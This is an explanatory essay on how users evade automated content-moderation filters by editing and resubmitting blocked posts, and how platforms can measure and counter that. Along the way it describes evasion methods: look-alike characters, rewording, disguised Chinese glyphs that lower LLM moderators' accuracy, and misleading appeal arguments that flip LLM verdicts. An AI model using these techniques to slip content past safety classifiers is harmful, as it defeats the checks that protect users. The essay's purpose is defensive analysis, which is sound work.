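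Most of these later approvals probably followed honest corrections. Apple cited its performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 1,354,418 rejections in 2025, about 65 percent of the total. It cited its safety guidelines in only 151,159, or 7 percent. (A rejection can cite more than one guideline.) A developer whose app crashes wants to fix it as much as Apple does, whereas a ticket seller cannot comply with the forum's rule without giving up the sale. Apple also uses human reviewers alongside AI, who can check whether the developer fixed the problem.

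Some developers surely disguise a forbidden feature and resubmit. Apple removed 90,608 apps from the App Store for fraud in 2025, but it does not report how many of them it had rejected before approving them. That number would be much more informative about evasion than the 387,087 approvals, most of which are no cause for concern.

### What platforms could publish

Platforms could fill most of the gap in their reports by publishing the share of blocked submitters who try again, the number of attempts per item, and the time from the first block to a version that passes. Apple publishes none of these. OpenWeb came closer with its 2020 test of nudges, but it counted disguised insults as successes along with polite revisions.

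A platform could compute all three from its logs if it records the time, account, content and verdict of each submission. After each first block, it would track similar submissions from the same account until a version passed or seven days ran out. A platform that wants to catch copies already needs some way to compare content. In a document published by Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, YouTube says that machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed.

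People would then have to read a sample of the successful series, because they could not tell honest edits from evasive ones using the logs alone. Suppose the ticket forum blocks one post from each of 1,000 members, and moderators later judge that 700 of the posts broke the rule.

| What happened within seven days and ten attempts | Members |
|---|---|
| Sent no further version | 600 |
| Tried again without success | 160 |
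| Succeeded after dropping the offer | 90 |
| Succeeded with a post that had never broken the rule | 90 |
| Succeeded with the offer still in the post | 60 |

In this invented example, 40 percent of blocked members tried again and 24 percent, or 240 members, got a version through. Only 60 of those successes were evasive, so the attack success rate is 60 of the 700 prohibited posts, or about 9 percent. Another 90 members changed their posts as the forum wanted, and the remaining 90 had to reword posts that the filter should have allowed the first time.

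The fixed period matters because some people are still trying when the data end. If the forum published only the average time to success, it would leave out everyone who had not yet succeeded and make evasion look faster than it is. It could instead report the share who succeed within an hour, a day and a week of the first block, counting only blocks with a full week of data after them.

Such figures would still miss some evasion. A new series starts if a seller returns with a new account or a friend posts the offer instead. The software may also fail to link a heavily reworded version to the original. Conversely, a member who sells tickets every week may reuse the same wording for a different concert, and the software could mistake the new offer for another attempt at the old one. The platform could estimate both kinds of mistake by having people check a sample of the links, and publish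 the result with the figures.

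## What a filter should tell the people it blocks

If the ticket forum had explained its blocks, some members would probably have dropped their offers or reworded their harmless posts sooner. Members who disguised their offers would probably have got them through sooner too. The forum can't help only the honest members, because it doesn't know who they are when it blocks a post.

### From a score to silence

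The table lists six possible responses, roughly from the most revealing to the least.

| Response | What an honest author gains | What an evasive author learns |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical score | Can see whether a rewording helped, but not why | How far each edit moved the post towards the threshold |
| The offending words | Knows what to change, even if the post broke no rule | Which words to disguise |
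| The rule broken | Can follow the rule, or see that the filter misread the post | Very little, if the rule is public |
| A bare block | Knows that the post isn't up, and can appeal | That this version failed |
| A delayed decision | The same, but perhaps too late to matter | The same, with fewer rounds of editing a day |
| Silent reduction of reach | Nothing | Nothing, until they check whether others can see the post |

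A score from 0 to 1 with two decimals can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information. A pass-or-block verdict can carry at most one bit. The extra detail helps an attacker search for an edit that passes, as the padlock example showed, but an honest author, such as the member who wrote the fraud warning, would not know what to do with a score of 0.84.

Showing which words caused a block, as Roblox does by masking them, helps honest and evasive authors alike. Showing the rule is different because it reveals the policy rather than how the filter works. A member who didn't know that the forum bans resale needs to read the rule to follow it, while a seller who already knows the rule learns almost nothing, except which classifier the post set off if the platform has many. But the rule doesn't much help the member who posted the fraud warning either, since they aren't selling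 anything and may never guess that "selling" and "tickets" caused the block. If the forum keeps the words secret, wrongly blocked members need someone to reread their posts.

Platforms can also show everyone the rules before they write, which reveals nothing about the filter. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) counts at least three field experiments, on Reddit, Nextdoor and Facebook, in which this reduced rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour. Such designs assume that some people break rules in good faith.

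Explanations after a removal seem to help too. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, in which Reddit users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Some of that drop could be due to users disguising violations so that moderators missed them. Zhou and colleagues conclude, however, that for the most serious violations, moderation can drive people away but better wording alone won't make them comply.

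### Rules that appear while people write

Reddit's Post Guidance feature gives authors feedback before they submit a post. A community's volunteer moderators write rules, and the software checks the draft against them each time the author edits it. If the draft breaks a rule, the author sees a message, and the software can block submission. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and a title without one brings up a reminder.

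*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) tested the feature on 97,616 people in 33 communities over 63 days in the summer of 2023. When someone opened a community's page for writing a post in a desktop browser, the researchers randomly assigned them to see the guidance or not. They then tracked each person's activity in that community for 28 days.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
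|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that survived moderation | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Survivors as a share of submissions | 43% | 53% |

People with guidance submitted 13 percent fewer posts, yet more of their posts survived. The study estimates the increase at 5.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 11.2 percent), and the raw counts give 5.4 percent. AutoModerator, Reddit's tool for automatic removals, removed 34.9 percent fewer of their posts, and other users reported their posts 9.4 percent less often.

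Their posts also drew 28.6 percent more comments and 36.1 percent more upvotes, which suggests many of the posts really were better. But they competed for attention with posts written without guidance, so the gain would probably shrink if everyone had the feature.

#### Compliance or evasion

None of these counts shows whether people followed the rules or just satisfied the filter's patterns. Someone who adds a question mark to "I had pizza for dinner" still hasn't asked a question, but the post counts as a success unless a moderator removes it.

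Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that some users were doing this, because removals by human moderators did not fall along with automatic removals. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance had 17.7 percent more content removed by moderators. The researchers take this as a sign that the messages helped some users get past AutoModerator, whose rules often resemble those in Post Guidance.

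The 17.7 percent increase is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. Submissions fell by 13 percent while moderators removed about as many as before (2.7 percent more, which could be chance), so removals per submission rose by about 18 percent. Evasion could cause this, but so could authors following the guidance in good faith. Suppose a post lacks a required tag and is also off topic. Without guidance, AutoModerator removes it for the missing tag. With guidance, the author adds the tag as instructed, and a moderator then removes the post for being off topic.

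To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the draft that triggered the message with the post that followed, as Twitter did for its prompt. Even Twitter's main result has the same weakness as OpenWeb's test. Users who saw the prompt sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies, but Twitter counted a reply as offensive if it scored above the classifier's threshold, so an insult disguised with enough asterisks could count as an improvement.

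As a better check, Twitter also asked people to judge 1,113 edited replies without showing them the drafts. A majority judged the reply not toxic in 34 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent in the sample Twitter had labelled before the test. Some of the difference may be because people with milder drafts were more willing to edit them, but asterisks alone would probably not have convinced so many readers that the replies weren't toxic.

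Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend Post Guidance for people who want to follow the rules, and AutoModerator for spam and other deliberate abuse. That seems right, because a spammer who sees the guidance can test drafts against the rules without submitting anything. It is safe to show everyone a rule about question marks, but not a list of words that scammers use.

### The case for secrecy

The usual security advice is to tell blocked users as little as possible. *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview for people who build detection systems, recommends giving minimal feedback, delaying it as long as possible and leaving out detailed error codes and confidence values. A defence lasts longer if spammers are slow to notice that their messages are being blocked.

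Shadow banning takes this furthest. The platform hides a user's posts from others, or shows them to fewer people, while the user still sees them as normal. A developer of FogBugz, a project management system with a discussion forum, explained in 2006 that spammers who came back to check on their spam would find it still there and so have no reason to try again.

On the ticket forum, a seller who doesn't know an offer was blocked won't edit it. But the seller can find out by logging out, opening a second account or asking a friend to look, and a script can check after every post. Shadow banning therefore works best against people who don't check, many of whom would have given up after an ordinary block.

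Silent blocking also affects people who did nothing wrong. In 2019 a Reddit user discovered that the site had been hiding their comments by mistake for about a year. If Reddit had told them about the block, they could have appealed on the first day.

Secrecy also encourages mistaken beliefs about what a filter blocks, like those of some TikTok creators. People then disguise content that the filter would have allowed. This burdens the platform too, because its filter has to distinguish a growing number of these disguises from attempts at evasion.

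Telling people about blocks may not drive them away, as a platform might fear. In an experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, people who saw the guidance were active on only 1.4 percent fewer days, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger drop was plausible because, as they point out, Reddit users often don't notice a removal and may carry on as if the post had succeeded.

### What Article 17 requires

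EU law limits how secretive a platform can be. Article 17 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies when a service removes or demotes content, stops payments for it, or suspends a user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The law's preamble lists shadow banning among these restrictions.

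The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, including any use of automated tools. It must identify the law or contractual term that the content broke, explain why the content broke it, and include instructions for contesting the decision. The user must receive it by the date the restriction begins.

The service owes no statement if it has no contact details for the user, if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or if it is carrying out an official order to act against illegal content. The preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples for the second exception. A platform may therefore still silently hide a spam network's output, but the exception hardly fits a forum member with two spare tickets. The DSA exempts small companies from some other duties, such as running a complaints system, but not from the duty to provide this statement.

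Article 17 requires a service to give reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", with enough information for the user to contest the decision effectively. It does not require the service to reveal scores or trigger words. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that this standard has no benchmark, so each platform decides how much detail to give. More than 99.8 percent of the statements in the EU's public database rely on the platform's terms. Most of these statements cite a violation without explaining it, which is little better for the user than a block with no explanation.

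Platforms' disclosures about automation can be unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labeled no statement of reasons as fully automated.

Users can enforce the duty in court, although few are likely to. In 2024 a Dutch user won a case against Twitter in the Amsterdam District Court after the company demoted his account without giving him such a statement.

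### Random verdicts

A platform can give people a verdict but make it harder to learn from by adding randomness. Suppose the ticket forum adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.12 to each score it shows. In the linear example, leaving out "cheap" lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.67. That drop is no larger than a typical error, so a seller who sees one noisy score for each version can't be sure that the edit helped.

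Random errors tend to cancel out, however. If the seller submits a version *n* times and averages the scores, the standard deviation of the average is 0.12/√*n*. After 16 submissions of each version it is 0.03, and the difference between the two is fairly clear. With the noise, one comparison takes 32 submissions instead of 2. That would deter someone typing by hand but would hardly slow a script unless the forum also limited attempts.

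Most filters show only a verdict, and verdicts are harder to randomise. If the forum sometimes lets through posts that score above the threshold, a seller can resend the same offer until it gets through. The forum can therefore randomise only by blocking some posts it would otherwise have allowed.

Random blocking also harms honest members. In the example from the beginning, 294 acceptable posts and 20 ticket offers a day score between 0.6 and 0.8. If the forum blocks half of these at random, it stops about 10 more offers and 147 more acceptable posts. A seller whose offer falls in this range has a 50 percent chance of getting it through on each try, and a 97 percent chance within five tries. An honest member has the same odds but may well give up after the first block, or conclude that the forum doesn't want the post.

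The forum could instead tie the random choice to the text, so that identical posts always get the same verdict and resending an offer unchanged achieves nothing. But adding a greeting would create a new text and trigger a new random choice, unless the forum recognised both versions as the same offer. Random verdicts are also hard to reconcile with a duty to give reasons, because the true reason for some blocks would be chance.

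### Delayed verdicts

Delays slow down a submitter who uses each verdict to plan the next edit. If every verdict takes an hour, that submitter needs about a day and a half to make the 35 attempts that give an even chance of getting past the 98 percent filter. Someone who writes 35 versions in advance and sends them together needs only an hour, though 35 similar posts at once are easier to notice.

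The forum also has to decide whether other members can see a post during that hour. If they can, the seller may find a buyer before the verdict. If they can't, every honest member has to wait an hour for each post to appear. Under Article 17, the forum can't hide a post now and wait until next week to explain why.

A delay after the block avoids most of these problems because it affects only people who try again. *Posting Content and Comments*, design advice from the Anti-Defamation League, an American anti-hate organisation, recommends limiting how many times users can try to fix a comment and making them wait before they retry. A ten-minute wait is a minor inconvenience for someone making one honest correction, and it would stretch those 35 attempts to almost six hours.

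### Appeals as another attempt

An appeal gives a submitter another chance at a favourable verdict, so a platform should count it as an attempt. Suppose each edited offer has a 2 percent chance of passing the ticket forum's filter, and an automated appeal wrongly reinstates 10 percent of prohibited posts. With ten edits and no appeals, the seller has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one version through. One appeal raises that to 26 percent. Allowing an appeal against every block raises it to 72 percent, because each blocked version then gets a second, much easier test. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which overstates the seller's chances.

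An appeal that runs the same classifier on the same text will nearly always return the same verdict. A different model can correct some of the first one's mistakes, but it will also make new ones. If the model reads the submitter's arguments as well as the post, the submitter can vary the arguments and leave the post unchanged. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that misleading feedback, presented in its tests as coming from reviewers, can cause moderators built on language models to change correct verdicts.

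Article 20 of the DSA requires larger platforms to give users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which may not rest solely on automated means. Under Article 23, a platform must temporarily stop handling complaints from anyone who frequently submits clearly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

The ticket forum could allow one appeal for each blocked post, shared across all its edited versions, and have a moderator decide it. The seller would gain only one extra attempt, and the moderator could recognise "two spare seats" as an offer. The moderator could also see that the fraud warning isn't selling anything, so the person who wrote it wouldn't have to learn which words the filter counts.

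## Recognising an edited copy of blocked content

A platform can catch edited resubmissions by keeping a record of blocked content and comparing each new post with it. The simplest methods compare characters or pixels, and the most elaborate estimate what the content means.

| Method | What it compares | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Characters, after tidying | "tickets" with one Cyrillic letter | "tikkets" |
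| Approximate matching | Spelling | "tikkets" | "seats" |
| Perceptual hash | The rough look of a picture | A smaller copy of a photo of the tickets | A new photo of the same tickets |
| Embedding similarity | Approximate meaning | "Two spare seats for Saturday" | A code word that only members know |
| Language model | The post and the rule | Most of the above, at a higher cost | Some heavily disguised text |

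A post matched to an earlier one receives the same verdict, even if that verdict was wrong. If a classifier wrongly blocked a warning about fake tickets, better matching will also block honest rewordings of it.

### Tidying the characters

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses to store text as numbers, assigns different numbers to the Latin letter "c" and the Cyrillic letter "с", although most fonts draw them identically. A filter that searches for "tickets" will miss a version with the Cyrillic letter, which readers can't tell from the real word.

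Normalisation converts the submitted text to a standard form. The software replaces variant characters, such as the full-width letters common in East Asian typing, with their ordinary equivalents. It then changes capitals to lower case and removes invisible characters. Finally, it uses a table of look-alikes to replace characters that resemble each other with a single standard character. The filter can then compare the result with a list of banned words that has gone through the same steps.

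The Unicode Consortium publishes a look-alike table in its Technical Standard 39, which deals with problems such as deceptive web addresses. The table is less useful for moderation. It pairs the digit 1 with the letter "l", not with "i", so "t1ckets" becomes "tlckets" and still doesn't match "tickets". It also treats "m" as a look-alike of "rn", which gives "modem" and "modern" the same standard form. That helps to spot fake web addresses, but a filter for ordinary posts would treat the two words as the same.

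A platform can add its own substitutions, such as "i" for 1, but these would turn "row 1" into "row i". The filter should use the normalised text only for comparison and keep the original for everything else. Normalisation does not correct "tikkets", because its letters are all ordinary already.

### Approximate spelling

A filter can catch misspellings using edit distance, the measure from the study of Instagram hashtags. The filter calculates the distance between each word in a post and each banned word, and flags any word within a set limit.

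The software finds the distance by comparing the beginnings of the two words and working towards the ends. Let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other. It is the smallest of three numbers:

- *D(i − 1, j)* + 1, if the last step deletes a letter
- *D(i, j − 1)* + 1, if the last step inserts a letter
- *D(i − 1, j − 1)* + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the two current letters are the same and 1 if the last step has to replace one with the other

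The value for the two complete words is the edit distance. Here are some distances from "tickets".

| Word | Changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| t1ckets | Replace "i" | 1 |
| tikkets | Replace "c" | 1 |
| rickets | Replace "t" | 1 |
| thickets | Insert "h" | 1 |
| jackets | Replace "t" and "i" | 2 |
| tkts | Delete "i", "c" and "e" | 3 |
| tix | Replace one letter, delete four | 5 |

A filter that blocks any word within one edit of "tickets" catches "t1ckets" but also blocks a parent who mentions a child's rickets. A limit of three edits would catch "tkts", but it would also block "jackets", "pockets", "buckets" and "rockets", and would still miss "tix".

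If the filter uses a dictionary to ignore correctly spelled words, the parent can write about rickets. But sellers can then offer "two wickets for Saturday", and other members will soon understand what they mean. The filter could also count a swap between look-alikes, such as "1" for "i", as a smaller change than a swap between "t" and "r". This ranks "t1ckets" closer to "tickets" than "rickets" is, but it doesn't help the filter catch "wickets".

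The surrounding words are a better guide than spelling alone. "Selling two wickets for Saturday, 90 each" makes little sense unless the writer means tickets, while "Australia lost two wickets before lunch" makes sense as it stands. To use that difference, the filter needs a model that can estimate which words fit a sentence.

### Fingerprints for pictures and video

Platforms recognise known images and videos by their hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so the platform can recognise only exact copies. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar codes.

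One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down. For each pair of neighbours in a row, it records whether the left pixel is brighter than the right. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a code of 64 bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their codes and reports a match if the number is below a limit.

Saving a photo at lower quality might change 4 of the 64 bits in its code, while cropping it heavily might change 25. Unrelated pictures differ in about 32 bits on average, so a limit on differing bits high enough to catch the cropped copy would also match many unrelated photos. For video, software can compare sequences of codes calculated from a series of frames and fingerprint the soundtrack separately.

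#### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the stream, and nobody reported it while it was live. Facebook's classifiers did not detect it. Rosen (2019) explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company needed many thousands of examples to train a classifier for a type of content, and had few of this kind.

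Hash matching, in contrast, needs only one example. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed the original video and hashed it so that its systems would automatically remove similar copies. But someone on the online forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy, and people were spreading it from there.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million during upload and took down around 300,000 after they had appeared, so about one in five of the copies it found had got past the upload check. The share for all copies was presumably higher, because these figures exclude copies Facebook never found.

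Rosen blames the number of different versions. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made the video harder to match, for example by filming a television or recording their computer screen. Websites also re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants and began matching soundtracks to catch videos that had changed too much to match visually. It did not report how many of the 300,000 came from deliberate edits.

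There were 1.5 million copies and at least 800 variants, an average of almost 1,900 copies per variant. So most uploads must have repeated a version somebody had already made, even though the edits defeated the first hash. Each time Facebook found and hashed a new variant, it could block later copies.

Facebook also made the task easier by banning every copy, including excerpts in news reports and in posts that condemned the attack. A hash can identify the footage but can't show why someone is sharing it. Many people would accept a total ban on a video of a massacre, but a ban like that would be hard to justify for most content.

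#### Shared databases

Sharing hashes lets a platform block a file that another platform has already found. After Christchurch, Facebook shared its variants through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017. At the end of 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes in its database for 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and around 200 PDFs. About 13 percent of the hashes were labelled with a specific attack, and 31 percent of those concerned Christchurch. Nearly six years after that attack, it accounted for roughly 90,000 hashes, or 4 percent of the database.

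Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove content that matches this database or respond in some other way, so a news archive and a children's game could treat the same video differently. A mistaken hash could still spread one company's error to many platforms. Members can say whether they agree with a hash, but only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback. Most of it was positive, though that is weak evidence about the hashes without feedback.

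GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. GIFCT activated its emergency procedure for attacks with an online element 14 times, twice as often as in 2024.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a similar list for images of child sexual abuse. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. Human assessors view every item before it goes on the list. In 2025, 54 members subscribed to it. The total doesn't distinguish exact from perceptual hashes, so it shows how much known material members can check for but not how well they can recognise altered copies.

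### Comparing meanings

A spelling check can't connect "two spare seats" with "two tickets", but an embedding model often can. It turns each post into a list of several hundred numbers or more, which one can think of as an arrow. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom divides that sum by the lengths of both arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a result near 0 usually means the posts have little in common. The filter flags a post if its similarity to any blocked post is above a threshold.

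Disguised spelling can still lower the similarity score, because the embedding model has to process the characters first. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of moderation on disguised Chinese text, gives an example of an offensive phrase with its characters altered in three ways. The altered versions scored 0.67, 0.58 and 0.54 for similarity to the original, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would have missed all three. One phrase can't show how common the problem is.

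A more basic problem is that posts on the same topic can have different purposes. In this example, which uses invented scores, the forum compares new posts with the blocked offer of two tickets.

| New post | Similarity | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone sent me 'selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each'. Where do I report this?" | 0.88 | No |
| "Two spare seats for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.86 | Yes |
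| "Please don't buy from people selling Saturday tickets for 90" | 0.81 | No |
| "Two umbrellas for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.74 | Yes, if members know the code |

No threshold classifies all four correctly. A threshold low enough to block the offer of seats also blocks the member who wants to report a seller, and lowering it further to block the umbrellas also blocks the member who is arguing against resale. Reports and counter-speech (posts that argue against harmful ones) tend to score high because they repeat or describe what they object to.

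Reclaimed words are harder still. Suppose some members of the forum, tired of being called touts, name their quiz team "The Touts". Teammates use the word as a joke, but a stranger may mean it as an insult. The text can be identical in both cases, so the filter would need to know who is speaking to whom.

Wang and colleagues label text as benign if it quotes, reports or criticises offensive language without endorsing it. People find such distinctions difficult too. Two annotators independently labelled each of the 980 test items, and their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then reviewed the disagreements and decided the final labels.

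For these reasons, similarity is better for choosing which posts to check more closely than for blocking them outright. The forum could send every post with a similarity above 0.7 to a moderator or a more capable model, which would then read far fewer posts.

### Asking a language model

A language model can take the post and the forum's rule as input and return a verdict with a reason. It can in principle distinguish a member offering tickets from one reporting an offer. When the text is disguised, the model has to read the characters, recover the intended message and judge whether that message breaks the rule. SinoGlyphBench tests which of these steps fail.

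Wang and colleagues disguised Chinese characters in two ways. The first splits a character into its parts, so 加 becomes 力 and 口. The second replaces the parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as the Japanese カ and ロ. The researchers kept only substitutions that people could still recognise. When two annotators saw 572 of the altered forms without context, they named the original character 99 percent of the time.

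Twelve language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the posts with and without disguise, in 176,916 paired comparisons. Of the verdicts that were correct for the original text, 75.7 percent stayed correct after the disguise. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points because many verdicts also changed from wrong to right. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points. The second increase could affect people who use unusual spelling innocently.

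The models kept 81.6 percent of their correct verdicts when the researchers disguised only background words, 77.3 percent when they disguised only the words that determined the label, and 68.3 percent when they disguised both. A submitter who disguises a whole post is therefore more likely to get it past a classifier than one who disguises only the offending word, but the post will be more tiring to read.

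#### Where the errors arise

Wang and colleagues had each model write down the text it saw, the message it thought the author intended, and its verdict, so that they could find the first step at which an answer went wrong. Models misread the text in 17 to 34 percent of answers, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the transcriptions. In another 10 to 15 percent, the first error was in recovering the message, and in 27 to 39 percent it was in judging the message.

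On a smaller, balanced set of 157 posts, the models agreed with the final labels only about 65 percent of the time even without disguise. Many of the judging errors would presumably have happened anyway, some of them on posts that people also disagreed about. The high figure for judging therefore doesn't mean that disguise mainly affects judgment. Still, the figures suggest that a tool which restored the original characters perfectly would leave many wrong verdicts.

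The researchers tried two main remedies on the balanced set: warning the model in its instructions that the text might be disguised, and showing it a picture of the text in case it could see resemblances that are not apparent from the character codes. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct when the text was disguised.

| Form of the post and disguise | Ordinary instructions | With a warning |
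|---|---|---|
| Text, characters split into parts | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Text, symbols from other scripts | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Picture, characters split into parts | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Picture, symbols from other scripts | 80.7% | 81.7% |

The warning helped in all four cases, but by no more than 1.5 points. Pictures helped with symbols from other scripts but made split characters harder. Only ten of the twelve models could take pictures, so the comparison with text is not exact. The researchers also tried a different font and examples of altered characters, but only on one family of models, and found no general solution. Extra training is not a reliable remedy either, since it barely helped the small moderators in EvoHarmBench.

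In these results, the model judged posts without having seen the originals. A platform that has already blocked a post could show the model both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. That should be easier than working out the meaning from the edited version alone, though SinoGlyphBench didn't test it. The model would still need to check the post against the rule, or it would repeat any mistake in the first verdict.

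#### When the model returns nothing

A language model can also fail by returning an empty answer. Some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and this can use up the whole output allowance, which a platform may limit to save money. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that monitoring software can then record a default score as if the model had given a verdict.

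With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid score in 100 tries each. For OpenAI's o3, the limit at which half the answers were valid was 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with added attack text. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered. If a platform allows posts by default when it gets no valid score, the posts that take the model longest to work out could pass unchecked. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure of the check. The platform could then try again with a higher token limit or send the post to a person.

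### A guarantee against small edits

Better matching reduces the number of edits that work, but a submitter can keep trying new ones. Certified robustness guarantees that no edit within a set limit changes the classifier's verdict. If a classifier is certified for a post up to three edits, every version within three edits gets the same verdict, however many the submitter tries.

One way to do this for text is to classify many randomly shortened copies. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to sorting text into any number of categories. The filter makes 1,000 copies of a post and deletes most of the words in each at random. A classifier trained on such fragments labels every copy, and the filter gives the post the most common label.

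Suppose the filter deletes each word with probability 0.9, and the submitter replaces one word. The replaced word disappears from 90 percent of the copies, leaving the same text as the original post would have, so the edit can change at most 10 percent of the votes. If the submitter replaces *r* words, all of them disappear from a fraction 0.9^*r* of the copies, so the edits can change at most a fraction 1 − 0.9^*r* of the votes.

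Now let *q* be the deletion probability, *a* the share of votes for the winning label and *b* the share for the runner-up. In the worst case, *a* falls by 1 − *q*^*r* and *b* rises by the same amount. The verdict can't change as long as

*a* − *b* > 2(1 − *q*^*r*).

Solving this for *r* gives the certified radius, the number of edits the guarantee covers:

*r* = log_*q*(1 − (*a* − *b*)/2), rounded down.

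Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds if the submitter adds or removes words as well as replacing them. If the filter labels 95 percent of the copies "block" and 5 percent "allow", the radius is five words. If it gives every copy the same label, the radius is six words, which is the most the guarantee can cover at this deletion rate, however obvious the violation. The filter has to estimate these shares from a sample, and in the tests the guarantee held with 95 percent confidence.

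#### Radius and cost

The following results are for the deletion rates that the researchers selected for each collection of texts, from 80 to 95 percent.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, certified classifier | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam and ordinary email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
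| Unreliable news, first collection | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news, second collection | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The method suits spam because signs of spam usually appear throughout a message, so a classifier can recognise it from a few scattered words. It reduces accuracy more on film reviews, perhaps because a single "not" can reverse the opinion and most copies will be missing that word.

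Each verdict takes 1,000 classifications, and the researchers used another 4,000 to calculate the radius. A forum with 10,000 daily posts would need 10 million classifications a day for the verdicts alone. That may be practical with a small classifier but hardly with a large language model.

Short posts are a bigger obstacle. The post "Selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me" has nine words. At a 90 percent deletion rate, 39 percent of the copies would contain no words at all. At a 50 percent rate, the copies would keep four or five words on average, but a vote of 95 to 5 would give a radius of zero.

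*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reduces the trade-off by deleting a larger share of words from long texts than from short ones. This raised the average radius by more than 50 percent across the tests, with at most a small loss of accuracy compared with a fixed rate. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them, so the copies remain closer to normal sentences. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend the guarantee to posts in which a picture and its caption are harmless separately but harmful together. They prove that one can't simply combine separate guarantees for the text and the picture, because a submitter can alter both at once. Their combined guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the text and a small total change to the pixels,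 but filming a screen with a phone changes nearly every pixel.

#### Why a rewrite falls outside

For the spam emails, the certified radius covered a median of more than 10^38 versions, but that counts every combination of words within six edits, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The few versions a submitter would want to send may lie outside the radius.

"Two spare seats for Saturday, 90 each, message me" is three word edits from the original offer, so a radius of two would not cover it. "Can't go on Saturday, so my pair is yours for 180" shares almost nothing with the original except the day, and no realistic radius for a nine-word post would cover it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. The classifier may still recognise the rewritten offer, but there is no guarantee that it will.

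The guarantee can also cover posts that should get a different verdict. "Seeking two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me" is one edit from the blocked offer, but the forum allows members to look for tickets. A filter certified to block the offer with a radius of one or more must also block the request.

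## Judging a message by earlier attempts

No guarantee covers every rewrite a ticket seller might try, but searching for one that passes leaves a record of earlier attempts. Suppose the forum's filter, with its threshold at 0.8, receives these posts from one member within 15 minutes (the scores are invented).

| Time | Post | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | "Selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.93 | Block |
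| 14:06 | "Selling two places for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.86 | Block |
| 14:11 | "Offering two places for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.82 | Block |
| 14:15 | "Two spare seats for Saturday, 90 each, message me" | 0.71 | Allow |

On its own, the last post looks no worse than many posts the filter rightly allows, but anyone who reads it after the other three can see that it makes the same offer for the fourth time.

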